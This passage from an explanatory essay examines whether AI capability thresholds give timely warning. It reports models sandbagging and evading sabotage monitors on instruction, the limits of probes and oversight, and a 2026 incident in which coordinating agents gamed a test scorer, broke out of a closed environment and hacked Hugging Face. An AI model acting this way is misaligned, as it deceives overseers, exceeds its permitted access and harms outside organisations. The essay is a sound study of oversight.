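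OpenAI also tested how well models could control their chain of thought when asked to, for example by writing only in lower-case letters. This matters because a model that can't control its written reasoning will have trouble using it to mislead a monitor. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI doesn't know why control increased so much. One cause that Korbak and colleagues had warned about is direct pressure from grading a model's reasoning, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant pressure of this kind.

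When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests, although a highly sensitive monitor with access to the full record of its work caught nearly every attempt. These results mainly show what the model can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. They still matter for the main reply to Bostrom, because that reply relies on systems being unable to conceal things well. The period in which monitors can be expected to catch sandbagging may already be ending.

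OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. If it can't, misbehaviour that needs long reasoning should still be visible. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's confidence on this point and treats some of the model's better behaviour as a warning sign. Better behaviour could come from better concealment, but successful safety training would also produce it, so it isn't much of a warning by itself.

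### Reading activations

Overseers can also look past the text at a model's *activations*, the numbers that its units produce as it works. A simple tool for this is the linear probe. Researchers give a model statements to process, instructing it to play an honest character in some cases and a dishonest one in others, and record the activations *a₁*, *a₂* and so on. They then find weights *w₁*, *w₂* and so on for which the score

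s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

is high in the dishonest cases and low in the honest ones, where *b* is a constant. When the model later does something else, a high score suggests that its activations resemble those of the dishonest cases.

In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, probes gave the best evidence against Cedar. Its probe scores were high on many tests, and the researchers later confirmed that the scores were lower when they supplied the password. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model, and they didn't work on Oak. The blue team couldn't be sure what the probes were measuring, so it gave them little weight and recommended deploying Cedar. This problem could be worse with a more capable system, because researchers have to calibrate probes on examples of deception they produced themselves. A system that deceived people for its own reasons might not show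 the same pattern.

Activations can also contain signs of evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write down. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements that found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. This suggests that tests affect the model internally in ways that ordinary use doesn't, but not that they change its behaviour. No method that examines activations is guaranteed to find everything, given the cryptographic limits on finding deliberately hidden behaviour.

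### How oversight could get worse

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that UK AISI published in May 2026, assesses whether these methods will keep working. It draws on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four "surfaces" that overseers can examine: internal activations, chain of thought, external actions, and communication between AI systems. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It concludes that current methods mostly work well on today's systems, but that the properties they depend on are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

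Some changes in how AI systems are built would affect several methods of oversight at once. Today's systems usually store memories and exchange messages as text, which people can read. Future ones might use lists of numbers instead. They might also keep updating their weights after release, so the model in use would differ somewhat from the one testers examined. Watching a system's actions would still reveal obviously harmful behaviour, but it would rarely distinguish sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from an honest mistake. The report rates methods that read activations as promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other kinds of oversight. Developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties, so they might not notice when oversight gets worse.

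The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how serious this is:

- whether models that reason in internal states will replace those that reason in text;
- whether monitoring actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm;
- whether honeypots, test situations that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence;
- whether a model that developers train to be honest about its reasoning will remain so outside training.

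In a post presenting the report, Taylor (2026) gives his personal view that current oversight is "pretty decent". He adds that problems are usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of them, as with the most difficult sandbaggers in the contest. If he is right, a system that schemes in the way Bostrom described may be easier to detect than one with a dangerous habit from training that never appears in its reasoning.

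## The objection that dangerous abilities may arrive too suddenly

Even if a system hid nothing, a capability threshold would give no warning if models could go from well below it to beyond the dangerous level between two tests. This could happen in two ways, either of which could occur without the other. An ability could appear abruptly as models grow, with no weaker version for testers to find. AI could also speed up its own development, in which case forecasts based on a trend that had held for years would place the danger much too far in the future.

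### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that such abilities can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of multi-step reasoning, where scores stay at the level of random guessing as developers add computing power, then rise well above that level. A tester who had seen five successive models score no better than chance would have no reason to expect the sixth to do better.

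A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results using continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and found mostly smooth improvement. They accepted that some real jumps might exist.

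*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the mechanism. Suppose that an underlying score *z* rises gradually with a model's scale *s*:

z = a log s + b

Suppose also that the test records a pass only if the underlying score *z* is above a fixed mark. The score never jumps, but the recorded result changes from fail to pass when *z* crosses the mark. A student who improves from 20 to 49 in an exam with a pass mark of 50 fails both times, so the recorded results show no improvement.

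### A task with fifty steps

The effect is strongest in long tasks where every step must succeed. If a model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes a 50-step task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 8% | 80% |
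| 99% | 61% | nearly 100% |

The model's error rate halves between the first two rows, but a tester who counts only completed tasks will almost certainly see no change. The success rate then rises from 8% to 61% between the last two rows. A tester who scored each step would have seen steady progress throughout and could have forecast the rise.

This answers the claim that jumps are unpredictable, but a predictable jump can still be dangerous. A program that has to complete all 50 steps to copy itself onto another computer does no damage if it fails at the last one, so the danger follows the steep column, which shows the chance of completing all 50. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a jump is a mirage depends on what the score means for mastery of the task, as well as on the score's mathematical form.

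The calculation also assumes that the steps are equally hard. If a model always succeeds at 49 steps and never at the fiftieth, its average success rate per step is 98%, and the formula gives a 36% chance of finishing. Its real chance is zero until it learns the missing step, after which it finishes every time. Testers therefore need to know which step the model is most likely to fail.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

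Some later experiments also found jumps on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three improved abruptly once the *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, fell below a certain level.

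*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. On longer sums, their results fell into two separate groups, even on a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token. So two training runs with identical plans can produce one model with an ability and another without it, and someone forecasting from the plans could give only the odds.

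Some tasks may even have a strict minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, and calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage reply. The result does refute the idea that every jump comes from scoring. But it gives less reason to fear a surprise, because developers choose the number of layers and could work out the limit in advance if they understood the task well enough.

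These experiments used arithmetic, exam questions and a specially constructed puzzle, so they don't show that a dangerous ability will appear abruptly in a frontier model. But they make it unsafe to assume that a better scoring method will always reveal gradual progress.

### Signs that come before a jump

If an ability appears at a particular pre-training loss, testers can track the loss instead of waiting for the ability to appear. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, so testers can estimate when the next model will reach the critical level. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that loss predicts abilities better than the number of weights does. But someone must first find the critical level by observing a model that has crossed it. Loss is also less informative about abilities that come from post-training,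 which accounts for a growing share of recent gains.

Fine-tuning, a short course of extra training on one task, might give earlier warning. If a few hundred worked examples raise a weak model's score well above chance, a somewhat stronger model may manage the task without them, and testers would have found the ability one generation early. But fine-tuning needs correct solutions to train on, as did the training that exposed a sandbagger in the auditing contest.

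Other researchers look for changes inside the network. The best-studied case is the *induction head*, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the name "Ada" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Lovelace". Kendiukhov describes a 2022 analysis of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, the models gained less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information) from seeing more of a text, and afterwards they gained about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 nats corresponds to making the correct next token about 1.5 times as probable.

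This jump had a precursor, because induction heads depend on simpler components that form first, in earlier layers. Kendiukhov suggests watching training for similar precursors of unsafe abilities, which would warn developers early enough to intervene before the abilities form. However, researchers recognised these components as precursors because they already understood the finished circuit. Nobody has a comparable understanding of the circuits a system would need to escape control.

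### A steep rise and a steady index

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, with the same standard software around each model. The March score alone gave little reason to expect this within six months.

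Progress looks much steadier when measured across many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Such an index can rise evenly while individual abilities jump at different times, so it is a poor guide to when any one of them will arrive.

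The scoring-rule reply may explain part of the ARC-AGI-3 result. If each score is treated as a probability and converted to odds, the best model goes from 1 to 199 in March to about 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds roughly tripled every month, both before and after July, so there was no sudden jump on that scale. But three points are very few, and it is easy to choose a scale that fits once the results are in. In March there was only one point, so there was no trend to extend.

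GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, when the Foundation tested it with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. That 37-point gain came without any new training. Testing every checkpoint would not catch a jump like this, because the weights don't change.

### AI that speeds up its own development

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. He argued that such a machine could design better machines than people could, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage.

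People now call this recursive self-improvement, but they don't agree on what the term means. Two researchers explain in a July 2026 note for METR that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people.

Strong feedback would break a forecast based on past growth. Suppose an ability doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take

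4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 18 months

instead of the 40 that the first doubling would suggest.

| Doublings | Growth | Months at a constant rate | Months if each takes 0.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 12 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 20 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 40 | 17.9 |

After two doublings, the forecast is wrong by less than a month, which could easily be measurement error. After five, it is wrong by more than six months, and the next five doublings take less than four and a half months. Most of the available time has therefore passed before an observer has clear evidence of acceleration.

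Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 20 months, which cannot happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the *generation time*, the time for one trip round the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. This condition is hard to meet if each trip includes a long training run. Ord also notes that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

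Testers would be in trouble well before the curve reached infinity. Suppose the company in the example always finishes one model every three months. To stay on the curve, its first model would have to be about 1.7 times as capable as its predecessor, and its sixth about 17 times as capable as its fifth. Each safety margin would therefore have to cover a larger jump than the last.

### How strong the feedback is

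*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu et al., 2026) analyses AI development as a network of effects. Each effect has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% more capable AI makes research 0.8% faster, and that 1% faster research makes AI 0.5% more capable. The loop then has a strength of 0.4, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. With a strength of 0.9 the total would be 10%, and with a strength of 1 the gains would continue without shrinking.

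They conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. Two of the paper's nine authors wrote METR's July note, which says that the least certain link is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They considered several things that could stop an acceleration, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

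Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) likewise accepts that AI is improving AI but denies that this leads to a sudden takeoff. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the older arguments, including Bostrom's, rest on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported.

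Some models of the whole economy produce runaway growth under certain conditions. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since full automation of software research is a large part of what people disagree about. Runaway growth may also take many decades to show if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause it, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

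On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers asked governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. Their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more because AI systems can run as many copies in parallel.

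Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that in one of their scenarios a year's advances take weeks. But they call an intelligence explosion far from certain, and say that limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent it. They and Naam therefore disagree more about how likely these obstacles are to stop the self-improvement loop than about what the obstacles are. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

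### Anthropic's rate of progress

The best evidence on whether development has already accelerated comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

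Few people had predicted this. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up had been rising, from at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

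Those models also help explain why Epoch's public index looks steady. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and Zvi points out that the public models alone are consistent with a constant rate. Outsiders could therefore have missed the acceleration while people inside the company had the data to see it.

METR's result has several weaknesses. The index covers work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal by saying the details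 would show other companies how to go faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public, which gave it a reason to welcome news of rapid progress.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports another objection from sceptics, who say that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its gains and seems to explain them. This conflicts with METR's finding about training compute, but companies also use computing power for experiments and for running AI assistants. Outsiders can't settle the matter because so much of the evidence is missing.

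Even if the figure of 1.9 is right, it doesn't amount to a runaway process. If the rate of progress doubled once and then stayed constant, four-month doublings would become two-month doublings, and ten of them would take 20 months. Only further measurements could distinguish a single speedup from doublings that keep getting shorter. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also judged that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

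The delay in publishing matters as much as the size of the effect. METR published its estimate about 13 months after the acceleration began. On the curve in the example above, almost five of the ten doublings would have happened by then, and the rest would take only about five more months.

### Automation of AI research as a warning sign

Because acceleration takes so long to show in test scores, several groups want to measure its cause. The September paper proposes requiring frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Embedded auditors would check the reports. Wu and colleagues list data that companies could measure and share.

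One such measure already exists. According to GovAI, the research centre that published a summary of the September paper, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work that AI automates is hard to convert into speed. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating 26% of the work gives a speed-up of 1.35, automating 90% gives 10, and automating 99% gives 100. A regulator who watched the share rise evenly towards 100% would therefore see most of the acceleration at the very end. The formula also leaves out the help that AI gives to work led by people, which METR found to be the main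 source of Anthropic's gains so far.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked that a large acceleration could come before AI could do all of the research. That omission could make a threshold take effect too late. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is quick but unreliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. In its May review, METR had made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey, including its small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

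Spending data depends less on people's memories. Willison (2026) discusses a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. The steepest rise began in late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, anyone who could see the spending data would have had about five weeks' notice that a much more useful model existed. But spending measures how much researchers use AI, not how much it improves their research.

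CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a July 2025 expert workshop, found that people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Both sides can fit the same new data into their views, so collecting more may not bring agreement, and an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

The September paper proposes a speed limit on capability growth, which would partly avoid this problem. A company would have to slow down once its measured progress passed an agreed rate, whatever anyone believed about the future. The limit would need a quick and fairly precise measurement. METR's took 11 weeks, and its overall range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3.

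## The objection that people would not recognise or act on a warning

A measurement gives people time only if they believe it and act on it. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was so wide that anyone who preferred to wait could point to the low end. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that every sign would leave room for this kind of doubt. He argued that nothing short of a running artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would convince everyone that the time to act had come.

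### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke from under a door is better evidence, yet people who see it often hesitate, while people who hear an alarm can walk out without looking foolish.

He attributes the difference to *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, but smoke doesn't, because each person may wonder whether the others think it is only steam.

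Yudkowsky suspects that many people who say they are too uncertain about AI to act are really afraid of what others would think. He suggests a test for someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and finds this too uncertain to act on. The person imagines that everyone else gives the same probability and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about AI wasn't what held them back, because the probability is still 50%.

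### The smoke-filled room

His main evidence comes from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, by the psychologists Latane and Darley (1968). Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Some were alone, some sat with two actors told to stay calm, and others sat in groups of three real participants.

| People in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
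|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student with two calm actors | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and didn't influence one another, at least one of them would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is far too large to be luck. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the other five groups did not report the smoke even after it had filled the room.

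It is less clear that embarrassment was the reason. The students who did nothing said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Most also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room.

In a companion experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who believed that others could hear it too were slower to get help, although nobody could see how they reacted. The psychologists attributed this to each person feeling less responsible. Making it socially acceptable to react wouldn't fix that. An AI company might similarly leave its rivals or a regulator to deal with a danger, even if nobody would laugh at it for speaking up.

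People also seem more likely to respond to danger outside the laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when the crowd was large. A street fight is harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke from a vent, though, so the smoke experiment may still be a fair guide to ambiguous dangers. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on whether the signs of AGI will stay ambiguous.

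### Experts shortly before a breakthrough

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people will fail to recognise the warning signs, because experts have misjudged other technologies that were almost ready. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Most other people only learned of atomic weapons from the news about Hiroshima.

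Yudkowsky argues that experts say a technology is fifty years away whenever they can't yet see how to build it, which may be true decades before it is built or shortly before. If so, experts are about equally likely to say this whether the technology is near or far, and their forecast should hardly change anyone's estimate of when it will arrive.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't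 come from any worked-out model of progress.

Yudkowsky's historical cases show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because he chose technologies that arrived sooner than people expected. He also accepts that Fermi knew better by the last three months before the chain reaction, when Fermi was in charge of the project. Insiders may therefore get a warning even if the public doesn't, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's acceleration.

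### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, agrees that fear of looking foolish makes people too slow to respond to danger. But in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*, Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms solve this problem, or that people need anything like a fire alarm before they act.

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left promptly when somebody in a vest told them to go. She thinks real alarms help mostly by alerting people who haven't noticed a fire, such as those who are asleep, but also because an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave. The official who wrote that rule could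 be cautious without looking frightened, because there was no smoke at the time.

On her account, concern usually builds in small steps. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person who takes the danger seriously makes it less embarrassing for the next. Her examples from science are damage to the ozone layer and early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In both, a few worried scientists persuaded others, and she knows of no single event that convinced everyone at once. People can therefore decide how much evidence they need, instead of having to choose between acting immediately and waiting for an alarm that never comes.

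Grace adds that fire alarms exist only because people build them. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks for AI before anyone has a reason to dispute them, and getting authorities to agree on what should happen when a model reaches them. Capability thresholds are an attempt at this. She also suggests an equivalent of fire wardens, employees with the authority to order a company to stop work on a project.

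Her view is closer to Yudkowsky's than this suggests. She concedes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and says in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated response to AI will come too late. Her examples also took years to unfold, whereas the illustrative lead time from METR's November figures is only seven or eight months.

### Signs that nobody agreed on

Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Few people would make that objection now, but people still disagree about how near AGI is.

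In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of two benchmarks meant to be very hard for AI: the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. It achieved the ARC-AGI-3 result when run with software that included OpenAI's own methods. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed that the model was AGI.

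Forecasts are just as far apart. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that April and May, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

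Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute set a high bar by asking about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But it also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A government that wanted to follow expert opinion would have to choose between differing forecasts.

Yudkowsky was right that no milestone would settle the question, although this was a fairly safe prediction, since almost nothing makes everyone agree. He was less accurate in expecting the heads of major research groups to keep writing articles that dismissed the danger. By autumn 2026, several of them were publicly asking for a slowdown. He did allow that the signs might become blatant enough for people to speak openly "very soon before the end", so he could take these public appeals as a sign that little time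 is left.

### The Hugging Face incident

A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a sign whose meaning people agree on, and it could come before any harm. A *warning shot* is a harmful incident that changes people's minds, even if no one had agreed beforehand what it would mean. It is useful only if people can recover from the harm. The clearest candidate so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

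OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and was running them in an environment meant to be closed. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that they set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided large problems into smaller jobs. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments. Around 700 agents eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

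The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took four more days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, people had by then been speculating for days about an "external AI agent".

There had been earlier signs. Shivam reports that agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised software in early July, but the agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. METR had also published a report in May documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges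 independent root-cause investigations*.

Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways round the test's automatic scoring. OpenAI had said in July that the models attacked Hugging Face to find the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

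On either account, the agents were trying to do well on a test, so the incident is weak evidence for the kind of long-term plot that Bostrom described. It is much better evidence that a developer can fail to notice hundreds of its agents working together on something nobody had asked them to do. Someone inclined to dismiss the incident could still say that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models and told them to hack.

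Other companies soon reported that their models had also broken into organisations, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google had disclosed this at the time, the public would have had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

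### What companies and governments did

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter. The letter fits Grace's account, since signing with a thousand colleagues takes less courage than speaking up first.

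On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought such agreement was rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

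Eight days later, an OpenAI model got past security controls during training and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The US government did much less. President Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord.

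Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it put off pre-training its next model until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Business Standard adds that the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and requiring new safeguards before each further step.

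### Whether the warning worked

People who think the warning worked can point to sacrifices by developers. Within about ten weeks of the attack, two leading developers had interrupted training, and both later asked for rules that would bind them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 further staff to follow. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the November delay. If so, the company acted on a risk before any new harm, as a warning is meant to make it do, but nobody can credit the delay to the Hugging Face incident with much confidence.

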